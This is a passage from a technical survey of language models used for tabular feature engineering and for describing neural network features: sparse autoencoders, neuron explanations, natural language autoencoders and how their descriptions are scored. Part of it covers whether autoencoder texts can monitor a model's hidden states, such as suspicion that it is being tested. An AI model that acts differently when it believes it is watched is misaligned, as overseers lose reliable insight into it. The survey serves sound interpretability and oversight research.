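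Hollmann and colleagues warn that the explanations can look logical without being grounded in reality, but they also show how the explanations can be useful. They made up a dataset of first names labeled "doctor" or "nurse", and in the sample that GPT-4 saw, every doctor had a man's name. GPT-4 proposed a column for names ending in "a" and explained in its comment that such names might be more common among women and that the professions might have a gender bias. Whether or not that reason is true, anyone who reads the comment can see what the model was relying on and reject the feature.

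### Longer searches and human advice

CAAFE improves one table step by step and never returns to an idea it has discarded. *LLM-FE* (Abhyankar, Shojaee and Reddy, 2025) instead uses an evolutionary search, like those that produce formulas in genetic programming. In each round, the language model writes three programs that add features to the data. The software scores them and stores the good ones in one of three separate groups. It then puts high-scoring programs from one group into the next prompt as examples to build on. The prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step about why the features are relevant.

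On 19 classification datasets, with GPT-3.5 writing the programs, LLM-FE had an average rank of 1.42 among seven methods. The average was 3.47 for CAAFE and 3.63 for OpenFE, a tool that builds every feature it can from a fixed list of operations and prunes the results without a language model. LLM-FE's accuracy gains were less dramatic, at most 1.5 percentage points over the raw columns on 17 of the datasets. The two large gains were on the balance scale and board-game endgames, again problems with exact rules. Abhyankar and colleagues found that removing the evolutionary refinement hurt performance more than hiding the meaning of the columns, so trial and error contributed at least as much as background knowledge.

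Li, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Learning*, see a different weakness, which is that the language model both proposes features and picks among them, although it is poor at estimating which will help. In their system it only proposes, 15 candidates at a time. A second, much smaller neural network learns from the features tried so far and predicts how much each candidate $e$ would improve the results. The system picks the candidate with the highest value of

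$$\text{UCB}(e)=\mu(e)+\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(e)$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted improvement, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of that prediction and $\beta$ sets how much weight uncertainty gets. The rule favors features that look good and features about which little is known.

A human expert can help with the choice, but answering questions is tiring, so the system asks only when the answer could matter. Suppose feature A has a predicted gain of 1.0 point, give or take 0.6, and feature B has 0.6 points, give or take 0.9. The system would pick A because its upper limit is higher (1.6 versus 1.5). But the ranges overlap, since A might be worth only 0.4 and B as much as 1.5. The system therefore asks the expert which feature looks more promising, if the total uncertainty (0.6 + 0.9) is above a set threshold. It treats the answer as evidence and updates its predictions, so it may still choose the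 feature the expert didn't pick.

In most of the experiments the "expert" was GPT-4o, which received SHAP values to guide its preferences. The team also ran a study with 31 people, all machine learning engineers, researchers or graduate students with a background in the field. The task was to build features for predicting whether airline passengers were satisfied, over 40 rounds. Li and colleagues assigned each person at random to one of three ways of working:

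- The person told the language model in words what feature to build in every round.
- The system above proposed and picked features, but the language model decided when to ask the person for a preference.
- The system used its own rule to decide when to ask.

People in the last group ended with better predictions than those who directed every round (p = 0.011). They also finished faster and reported a lower workload on a standard questionnaire (p < 0.001 for both). Compared with the group in which the language model decided when to ask, they were faster (p = 0.02) and reported a lower workload (p = 0.043), but the team reports no significant difference in prediction quality.

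These results are tentative because each group had about ten people. The people who directed every round had neither the questions nor automatic selection, so the gain over them does not show that the questions helped. The study did not measure whether anyone understood the features better. An expert who prefers one feature to another is judging which will raise the score, so that preference does not test the stated reasons.

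### A preference for simple operations

Language models may choose features that are easy to think of over features that work. To test this, Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2024), in *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data*, counted how often four language models chose each operation from a list of 21, such as adding two columns or averaging one column within groups defined by another. The models built each feature by applying one operation to one or two columns. The team compared these choices with OpenFE's on 27 datasets that none of the models seemed to have memorized.

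| Method | Most used operation | Datasets improved, of 27 | Mean relative change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFE | Rank within a group (13%) | 21 | +0.64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Multiply (32%) | 10 | −0.51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Divide (27%) | 6 | −1.16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mean within a group (19%) | 16 | +0.17% |
| Mistral 7B | Mean within a group (21%) | 14 | +0.16% |

Five operations made up over 90% of GPT-4o-mini's features, and four of them were basic arithmetic. For OpenFE, it took ten operations to account for 90% of the features. When the team replaced the operations' names with numbers and asked the model to choose at random, the preference for simple operations disappeared, so the preference did not come from their position in the list.

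Features from the two larger commercial models made predictions worse on average. The software had kept only features that improved results on validation data, but those improvements did not carry over to new cases. It is less clear that simplicity was to blame. Küken and colleagues examined the datasets with the largest changes and found that no particular type of operation explained them. OpenFE is also only a stand-in for the best possible choice, which nobody knows.

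A simple operation doesn't guarantee a readable feature either. "Age multiplied by clicks" is easy to compute but hard to interpret. "This student's rank by test score among students in the same region" uses an operation the study counts as complex, but a teacher would understand it at once. A model that avoids group comparisons may therefore miss some of the features that are easiest to explain.

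The team repeated the test with GPT-4o, a stronger model, on four of the datasets. It used operations somewhat more evenly on two of them but was still strongly biased toward simple ones. Abhyankar and colleagues later counted operations in the same way and found that multiplication and division made up as much as 75% of the total in CAAFE, while LLM-FE used group averages and other complex operations far more often. LLM-FE's prompt explicitly calls for complex features, and its search favors features that score well, so the bias toward simple operations seems to depend on the method as well as the model.

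### Whether readable features cost accuracy

Predictions might get worse if language models pick features because they make sense. The results for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini suggest this, as do the CAAFE results on four datasets that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended. On three of those datasets, at least one tool that ignores what the columns mean did slightly better than CAAFE.

With newer language models, however, CAAFE has outperformed OpenFE. Li and colleagues ran CAAFE with several language models on 13 datasets and measured the mean AUC (out of 100) of a neural network trained on the resulting features. OpenFE scored 83.5, while CAAFE scored 83.2 with GPT-3.5, 84.3 with GPT-4o and 85.5 with GPT-5. Most of these datasets are public, and the language models' training data may have included advice about them. One was a company's private dataset, which could not have been in the training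 data. On that dataset, CAAFE with GPT-4o beat OpenFE by 0.2 points with the neural network and by 0.9 with another type of classifier.

PromptFE also beat OpenFE, with an average score of 0.719 against 0.695. DIFER, which searches with a neural network and does not use column meanings, came closest at 0.709. The difference between DIFER and PromptFE was not statistically significant, but DIFER needed more than 2,000 candidate features and PromptFE only 200.

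On this evidence, letting a capable language model choose the features does not generally make predictions worse, and it often improves them. But these comparisons measured only prediction, without testing the assumption that a feature with a name and an explanation is readable. The searches that score best also tend to produce more complex features. Zou and colleagues found that their formulas became more deeply nested in the early rounds before leveling off, and the credit card feature is an example of the result. The extra accuracy may therefore come partly from features that are harder to explain. Testing this would require measuring both predictive accuracy and how well readers understand the features.

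### When the language model also fills in the values

CAAFE's code computes every value by the same rule, so anyone can run it and discover that `number-of-o-wins` counts the wrong player. Nobody can check a feature this way if it has no formula, as is common with text. For example, no simple calculation will produce a column for how rigorous a research article is.

Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, used language models both to build features and to explain them. GPT-4o used a description of a dataset and 40 sample rows to name the features and write a prompt for extracting them. GPT-4o-mini then extracted the values from every text. The five datasets covered research abstracts on coronaviruses, abstracts of Czech research articles graded by experts, questions to a bank, posts from an extremist forum and food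 recalls.

The readable features lowered accuracy on some tasks but not on others. A classifier that used them identified the type of food hazard correctly in 93% of cases, compared with 91% for one that used weighted word counts. When sorting bank questions into 77 types, its accuracy was 59%, compared with 77% for the word-count classifier.

The team then asked 41 people how relevant the features were to each task. Each person saw a short description of one dataset and rated 20 features from 1 to 5. Of the 100 features, 27 averaged at least 4, and only four averaged 2 or below. Balek and colleagues take this as a sign that the model rarely invents irrelevant features. The ratings support that, but they don't measure whether the model filled in the feature values correctly. "Presence of racial slurs" would be just as relevant to detecting hate speech if the model had filled in the column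 at random.

In another part of the study, the researchers chose some features themselves, and Llama 2, an open model from 2023, filled in the values for the Czech articles. One feature recorded whether an abstract contained grammar errors. Its correlation with the results of LanguageTool, a grammar checker, was only 0.14. A second feature rated how accessible the language was. The researchers expected accessible abstracts to have lower scores on the SMOG index, which uses the number of long words per sentence to estimate how many years of education a reader needs. Instead, the accessibility ratings had a weak positive correlation with SMOG scores, at 0.12.

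Neither outside tool is a perfect standard, since a grammar checker may mishandle technical terms and an abstract with long words can still be clear. A newer model would probably also do better than Llama 2. Abstracts that Llama 2 marked as containing grammar errors tended to get worse grades from the experts (a correlation of 0.22), while LanguageTool's results had no relationship with the grades. Llama 2 may have detected real errors that the checker missed, or it may have responded to something else, such as clumsy style or a general impression of quality, and labeled it a grammar error. The correlations fit either explanation. To find out which is right, people would have to mark the errors in a sample of abstracts and compare their marks with the model's.

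In the food recall data, one of the most informative features was `hazard_type`, which is in effect GPT-4o-mini's guess at the category the classifier was supposed to predict. Most of the decision happened inside the language model, where no formula shows how it arrived at "biological", although relying on a clearly named feature makes the classifier look easy to interpret.

The name of a feature can also lead people to act on it. The team used Llama 2's values to derive rules about what would improve an article's grade. One of the strongest was that raising rigor from medium to high would move nearly 17% of the articles from a bad grade to a good one. A researcher would naturally read this as advice to use better methods, even though Llama 2 rated rigor from the abstract alone. An author could raise the rating by rewording the abstract without changing the research, and nothing in the data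 shows that the experts would then give a better grade.

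## Describing a feature that a neural network has learned

A learned feature is a pattern that a neural network learns to respond to during training. The network's weights determine the feature's value exactly, but through so many calculations that nobody can read them as a definition. Researchers therefore have to infer the pattern from when the feature is active and what it changes. Most of them study features inside language models, so one language model often describes part of another.

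### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A neuron is a unit that computes one of these numbers. Many neurons are hard to describe because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns.

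A sparse autoencoder is a second network that developers train to split the activations into many features, few of them active at once. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, review 138 studies of the method. An encoder turns a list of activations $h$ into feature values $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from them. In a common version,

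$$z=\text{ReLU}(Wh+c),\qquad \hat h=b+Dz$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the values of $W$, $c$, $b$ and $D$. Each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature, meaning the amounts it adds to the activations. Training minimizes

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalizes feature activity, with $\lambda$ setting the balance.

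Suppose $h$ is (3, 4), $b$ is zero, and there are three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder could rebuild $h$ exactly from the first two features, with values 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with value 5. Training penalizes the sum of the values, so it favors using the third feature alone (5 instead of 7). This autoencoder has more features than $h$ has numbers, as real ones usually do. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports one trained on activations from GPT-4 that has 16 million features, too many for people to label by hand.

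Nothing in this training rewards features that people can name. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that one concept can be split among several features. A specialized feature can also take over part of a general one, so the general feature may be inactive on text that fits its description.

### Describing a feature from the text that activates it

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the basic procedure. They used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller OpenAI model from 2019:

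1. They ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation at every token.
2. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest activations.
3. GPT-4 received these excerpts with the activations marked, and wrote a short description of what they had in common.

They did this for all 307,200 neurons and scored each description by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, most scored poorly, and people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. More capable models wrote higher-scoring descriptions, so a current model would presumably do better with the same excerpts.

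A better model can't recover information that the excerpts lack, however. Here is an invented feature that responds to things someone owes that are past their due date, most strongly when the thing is schoolwork:

| Passage | Activation | Type of example |
|---|---|---|
| He handed in his essay two days late. | 9.6 | Strongest |
| Her coursework is a week overdue. | 9.2 | Strongest |
| The assignment arrived after the deadline. | 8.9 | Strongest |
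| The rent is three weeks overdue. | 4.8 | Weaker |
| The library book was due back last month. | 3.7 | Weaker |
| He handed in his essay two days early. | 0 | Near miss |
| The train arrived two hours late. | 0 | Near miss |

A language model given only the three strongest passages might write "schoolwork handed in late", which is too narrow because it leaves out the rent and the library book. "Deadlines and when people meet them" also fits those passages, but it is too broad because it includes the essay that came in early. The weaker examples show that the feature isn't only about schoolwork, but a model given them as well might write "lateness", which wrongly includes the train. A model that is also given the near misses has enough information to write "something owed, such as schoolwork, a payment or a loan, that is past its due date".

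Near misses take some effort to find. A sparse feature is inactive on almost all text, so a random inactive passage, such as one about volcanoes, rules out none of these descriptions. The problem has also occurred in practice. The list of contributions to the study by Bills and colleagues credits one member with noticing that the descriptions were too broad. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a description weakly supported if its only evidence is selected activating examples, and they ask for tests on counterexamples and similar features.

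Later versions of the procedure give the describing model more information. Some add passages that activate the feature only moderately. A prompt from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, marks how strongly each token activates the feature and lists the tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next. It then takes the model through a few steps, from picking out interesting tokens to writing the description.

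The same approach works on images. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two image models processing CT and MRI scans. For each feature, they took the 20 images that activated it most and chose the five least alike, which should discourage overly narrow descriptions. MedGemma, a model that reads images and text, wrote a description from these five images and their metadata. Another copy of MedGemma was then given the images with five descriptions, and it picked the right one for 83 of 100 features from one image model and 70 of 100 from the other. The test used the most coherent features, and the wrong descriptions were of randomly chosen features, so few were likely to resemble the right one.

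### Describing a feature from its effect on the output

A description based on activating text covers what triggers a feature but not what the feature does next. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods, which could be signaling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences. The same passages would activate it in either case. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of the GPT-2 XL neurons by intervening on the neurons, and found that even those with the most confident descriptions had little or no causal effect on the concepts named.

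Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe features from their effects instead, in two ways. The first, vocabulary projection, needs no text at all. It compares the feature's direction $v$ with the numbers the model uses to choose its next token:

$$w=W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

The matrix $W_U$ turns the model's final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and LayerNorm is a rescaling step. The describing model receives the 50 tokens with the highest values in $w$, which the feature promotes, and the 50 with the lowest, which it suppresses. This method takes only one matrix multiplication per feature, but it ignores anything later layers do with the feature.

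The second method, token change, runs the model on 32 short random passages, forces the feature to a high value, and records which tokens' scores change most. This measures the feature's actual effect on the scores, although the forced value may never occur in normal use.

In one example, a feature activates on text about competition in business and finance and promotes tokens about war. A description based on either the text or the tokens alone would be misleading, but together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

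To compare the methods, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions in both directions. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, a language model saw three sets of text, one written while the feature was forced high and two written while other features were, and had to pick the set that matched the description. The table gives one set of results for each test:

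| Basis of the description | Input test passed (Llama 3.1 neurons) | Output test passed (Gemma 2 autoencoder features) |
|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 85.6% | 49.2% |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2% | 56.5% |
| Token change | 74.0% | 54.9% |
| Guessing | about 50% | 33.3% |

Descriptions based on activating text better predict what triggers a feature, while descriptions from the output methods better predict its effects. For some models and feature types, the gaps reached 15 to 30 percentage points. Descriptions that used both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests, with gains of 6 to 10 points over the best single method on Gemma 2. Putting all the raw evidence into one prompt worked, as did placing the separate descriptions side by side. Asking a language model to merge the descriptions into one summary gave worse results.

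Even the best method in the right-hand column often failed a fairly easy test, in which the judge only had to tell the feature from two random ones. Output-based descriptions can also cover "dead" features, for which nobody had found any activating text, and the team used the descriptions to find text that activated some of these features.

### Agents that test and revise their descriptions

All of these methods produce a description in one attempt. An agent, meaning a language model that can run code and act on the results, can test its first description by looking for counterexamples. OpenAI tried a simple version of this in 2023. GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions after seeing each neuron's activations on them, which raised the scores.

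*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a fuller system called InterpAgent. It starts with one or more descriptions of a feature. For each description, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then runs them all through the model. It scores the description on seven measures and writes a revision based on where the description did worst. It outputs a ranked list of descriptions with the tests used to evaluate them.

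The first description of one feature was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The tests showed that it had missed the main trigger, informal French. The top revision was "Informal French syntax and colloquial expressions in tech troubleshooting contexts", and all four revisions ranked above the original. Near misses should reveal this kind of mistake, because an English prompt about troubleshooting would activate the feature much less than an informal French one.

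For another feature, InterpAgent never settled on one description. "Coding snippets and equations" and "Terms related to medical research and methodologies" scored almost equally well, and the revised descriptions scored lower than both. InterpAgent flagged the feature as polysemantic and reported the competing descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026) assumes from the start that a neuron may have several meanings. It separates these meanings, then uses the neuron's activations to revise the description of each.

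Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But up to four revisions were ranked against a single original, so if every feature went through all four rounds, a random ranking would still put a revision first 80% of the time. The agent also revised its descriptions to do better on the same measures that decided the ranking. The French example is more convincing because anyone can check it by giving the model French text.

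### Putting a whole internal state into words

Natural language autoencoders don't start with a feature. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, take all the activations at one token in one layer and return a few short paragraphs about them. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder with English text in place of the feature values. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives the activations $h$ in place of a word and writes a text $t$. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activations. The team trains the two together to minimize the average error

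$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\|h-R(t)\|^2$$

where $R(t)$ is the reconstructor's output. They report success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average activations and 1 if it is perfect.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the team first had Claude, Anthropic's language model, read many passages and guess which features of each passage a model would use to predict the next word. They trained both copies on these guesses, which brought the variance explained to about 0.3 or 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier style.

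The verbalizer's texts have led researchers to things they had not thought to look for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The texts mentioned Russian even before the prompt contained any obvious clue. The team suspected a fault in the training data and found examples in which only the question had been translated into English.

The team also tested whether editing a text would change what Claude wrote. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude usually ended the next line with "rabbit", and the text describing its activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to Claude's activations at the line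 break. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", though the team reports that the steering worked only about half the time.

The verbalizer's main weakness is that it invents details. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a passage's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about names and 24% about other details. Claims that recur at several neighboring tokens are more reliable, so the team reads the texts for repeated themes. The method also writes about 500 tokens for every token it describes, so covering all of a document longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical.

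### Whether these texts explain anything

Anthropic subtitled its public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld objected in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) that the training does not support this reading. A text can contain enough information to identify a set of activations and still be wrong about what they do.

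In a hypothetical example, a text contains the claims that the activations respond to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to rebuild the activations. If the second were replaced with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed activations, whether or not the claim was true.

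Rebuilding a formula from its description is a better test than rebuilding activations, because the second language model reads the description as ordinary English, and a false statement normally leads to the wrong formula. The reconstructor, however, is trained alongside the verbalizer. If the verbalizer wrote "a book about horses" whenever the text was about boats, the reconstructor could learn to rebuild the activations for boats from that phrase.

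*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that something close to this can happen. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and asked Claude for false statements instead of its usual guesses. An autoencoder that started from these statements explained 68% of the variance after training, compared with 70% for one that started normally, but a language model rated only 0.7% of its claims about the passages as true. The figure for the normal autoencoder was 7.6%, down from 21% before the main stage of training.

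The false texts probably worked because they were partly true. Claude nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly, even when told to make everything up. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which concerns that last word, still explained 67% of the variance. A little correct information can therefore be enough for much of the reconstruction, almost regardless of what else the text contains. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also describes a case in which the reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim.

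Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference between identifying and explaining by using a reconstructor to judge which of two texts better matched a set of activations. The verbalizer's text matched better than texts about other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It matched better than copies of itself with one claim changed to something false only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. The test assumed the verbalizer's original text was true, although it may also have contained errors. It covered only claims about the conversation, which a person can check by reading it.

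Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat the reconstruction score as proof. They recommend using the texts to form hypotheses and then checking those in other ways, as they did with the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept those checks, but point out that the evidence came from changing the activations and watching the output, not from the score. They are mainly concerned about claims that have no such check, such as whether a model privately suspects that someone is testing it.

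Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts mentioned testing more often in real tests than in ordinary use, and generally less often when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld answer that the same pattern would appear if the activations only tracked how artificial a prompt looks. They propose separating claims that identify the activations from claims about what the activations do, and marking the second kind as hypotheses until an experiment has tested them. They would also report the error rate on claims that can be checked, and treat it as the minimum error rate for claims that can't.

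The closest thing to a reply is *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), which appeared in November and does not mention the objection. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones, with a language model as the judge. The texts became vague when this was used throughout training. For a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary verbalizer had named two wrong universities, while the new one described an "academic event or presentation", "likely university setting". Using the reward only for a short final stage made claims more accurate with little loss of detail. But the judge neither rewarded nor penalized claims about the model's inner state, so the change does not address the claims that worry Šekrst and Geld.

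Two of their other tests address the objection more directly. In one, Qwen3-8B had to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. It usually did better when it read the verbalizer's texts than when it read the original writing, so the verbalizer's texts contain real information that the model uses poorly when asked directly. In the other test, Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If it answered the last question wrong, a judge had to tell from the verbalizer's text whether the mark was the reason. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the team's changes to the method clearly helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark, in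 which case no description of them could supply it.

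## Testing whether a learned feature's description is accurate

A learned feature has no formula that a reader could reconstruct from its description. Researchers instead test whether a reader can use the description to predict which passages activate the feature. The reader is nearly always a language model.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023, along with its neuron descriptions. A language model reads the description and a passage, then predicts how active the feature is at each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions $\hat a$ and the true activations $a$ over all tokens in all the test passages:

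$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar{\hat a}$ are the averages of the activations and the predictions. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed several cheaper alternatives to simulation, two of which are now common. In detection, the language model reads the description and five passages at a time, and predicts which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones the description refers to. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, testing 100,000 features on 100 passages each cost an estimated $588 for detection,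 $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation.

Researchers often report detection and fuzzing scores as balanced accuracy, which averages the share of activating items that the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating items that it rejects, so guessing gives 0.5.

The tests can give the same description very different scores. One feature of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, activates on the word "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because...". Its description, which began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 in fuzzing but only 0.43 in detection. The scorer could identify "is" as a linking verb when the word was marked, but so many passages contain linking verbs that the description was little help in picking out the ones that activate the feature. The description of a feature for web links scored 0.97 in fuzzing and 0.19 in simulation,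 because the scorer recognized a marked link but could not predict which parts of it would activate the feature.

A good description of a feature can still get a low score. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but they found no simple pattern in the text that triggers it. For such features, they propose testing the description against the feature's effect on the model's output.

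### How a vague description can pass

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a detection test has ten passages that activate the feature, five with "don't stop" and five with "won't stop", and ten that do not. If the scorer applies every description perfectly, the result depends on where the non-activating passages come from. Random passages will probably not contain "stop", while near misses contain it in other phrases, such as "bus stop" or "please stop".

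| Description | Activating passages accepted | Score with random passages | Score with near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The word "stop" | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 5 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With random passages, the vague description in the second row scores as high as the correct one and higher than the narrow one. But it does no better than guessing with near misses, because the scorer wrongly accepts all ten of them.

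Random passages are still the usual choice. Simulation has the same weakness, because predicting high activity on every "stop" barely lowers the score if the test has few other uses of the word.

Stricter tests have given worse results. EleutherAI had a language model write ten passages from each of 300 feature descriptions. For a significant fraction of the descriptions, the passages did not activate the feature. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether a neuron activates on every text about the described concept and on no others. It found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident descriptions. Lamsiyah and colleagues count correct predictions on new passages as only moderate evidence for a description.

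Scores also depend on which activating passages are used in the test. A language model wrote one description from the passages that activated a feature most strongly, and it was about buffers that separate or protect things. On test passages from the whole range of activation, this description scored 0.80 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection. A description written from a wider sample also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.95 and 0.93. The difference would not have shown up in a test that used only the strongest passages.

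### Scores from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI reported in 2023 that most of the neurons with high-scoring descriptions were "not very interesting". Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sampled 400 neurons from OpenAI's full set and also recomputed the scores of more recent tests from stored answers. The table puts them beside the results of Paulo and colleagues:

| Features | Scorer | Test | Typical score |
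|---|---|---|---|
| 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 (2023) | Simulation | 0.160 |
| Over 500 autoencoder features of Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | Fuzzing | 0.76 |
| The same | The same | Detection | 0.74 |
| 500 autoencoder features of GPT-2 small | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | Fuzzing | 0.864 |
| The same | Llama 3.1 70B (2025) | Fuzzing | 0.812 |
| 12 autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B | Language models (2025–2026) | Fuzzing | 0.794 |

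The simulation score is a correlation, so it isn't on the same scale as the other scores. The features and passages also differ from row to row, so the table doesn't show how much descriptions have improved. For comparison, random descriptions scored 0.51 in the tests on Gemma 2 9B.

Developers now use such scores to decide which descriptions people will see. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that detects AI-written text from features of Gemma 2 2B. They wanted reviewers and instructors to be able to check the reasons for a decision. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite described each feature, then used the description to predict, in broad bands, how strongly each of 50 documents activated the feature. The team kept only features whose predicted and true bands had a rank correlation above 0.7. On one set of unfamiliar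 texts, the best classifier built from these features had an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.856 for a version of Gemma 2 2B trained directly on the task. However, if a description is wrong despite its score, an instructor will get a wrong reason for an accurate prediction.

### Passing the test without the description

Chen asked how well a scorer could do without reading the description. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing tests of 500 random features of GPT-2 small, using results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Each test had 20 activating passages and five others. The software had cut the activating passages to 17 tokens around the point of highest activation, so the peak was at the ninth token in 91.3% of them. In the five other passages, it placed the marks at fixed positions that almost never included the ninth token.

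A rule that accepted every passage with a mark on the ninth token had a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models, which were given the description, averaged 0.838. Counting the marks worked nearly as well as the ninth-token rule, at 0.969, because the non-activating passages had more marks.

The stored tests do not include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code, partly by inferring which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marked positions in the non-activating passages were really random, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880, which is not reliably better than the language models. The counting rule doesn't depend on those positions. EleutherAI's current software no longer centers the passages by default, but it marks the same position in every non-activating passage, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978.

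OpenAI's simulation data allow a different shortcut. The files list each neuron's five strongest passages first, and predicting activity throughout those five and none elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 did not see the order, so it could not have done this. But the result shows that identifying the active passages can give a fairly good simulation score, even without identifying the words that activate the neuron. Predicting each passage's true average activation throughout that passage would score 0.288.

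It is less clear that language models exploit the shortcuts in fuzzing. Chen found 16 passages for which the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer, and checked how three language models had judged them. The models accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating passages with no mark on the ninth token, and rejected all five non-activating passages with one. This suggests that they did not rely on the position of the mark, although 16 passages is a very small sample. It is still unclear whether they used the number of marks.

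Chen also tested whether the shortcuts change which features seem well described. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The average simulation score across 49 features fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages to 0.331 on longer passages cut at random points. The features stayed in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.732. The absolute scores therefore look less trustworthy than the rankings, though some of the drop may come from differences in the length and mix of passages.

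Chen proposes cutting passages at random points and marking the non-activating ones in the same way as the activating ones. If the marks follow the same pattern in both groups, any rule that uses only the marks has an expected balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5. Chen proves this but does not build such a test. Chen also recommends reporting the best score a rule can get without the description, and the score when the descriptions are shuffled among the features. On the randomly cut passages, the best rule based on position scored 0.015. Shuffling the descriptions reduced Jev's score from 0.331 to 0.013 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.194 to 0.019, so both models were clearly using the descriptions.

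### One description for many features

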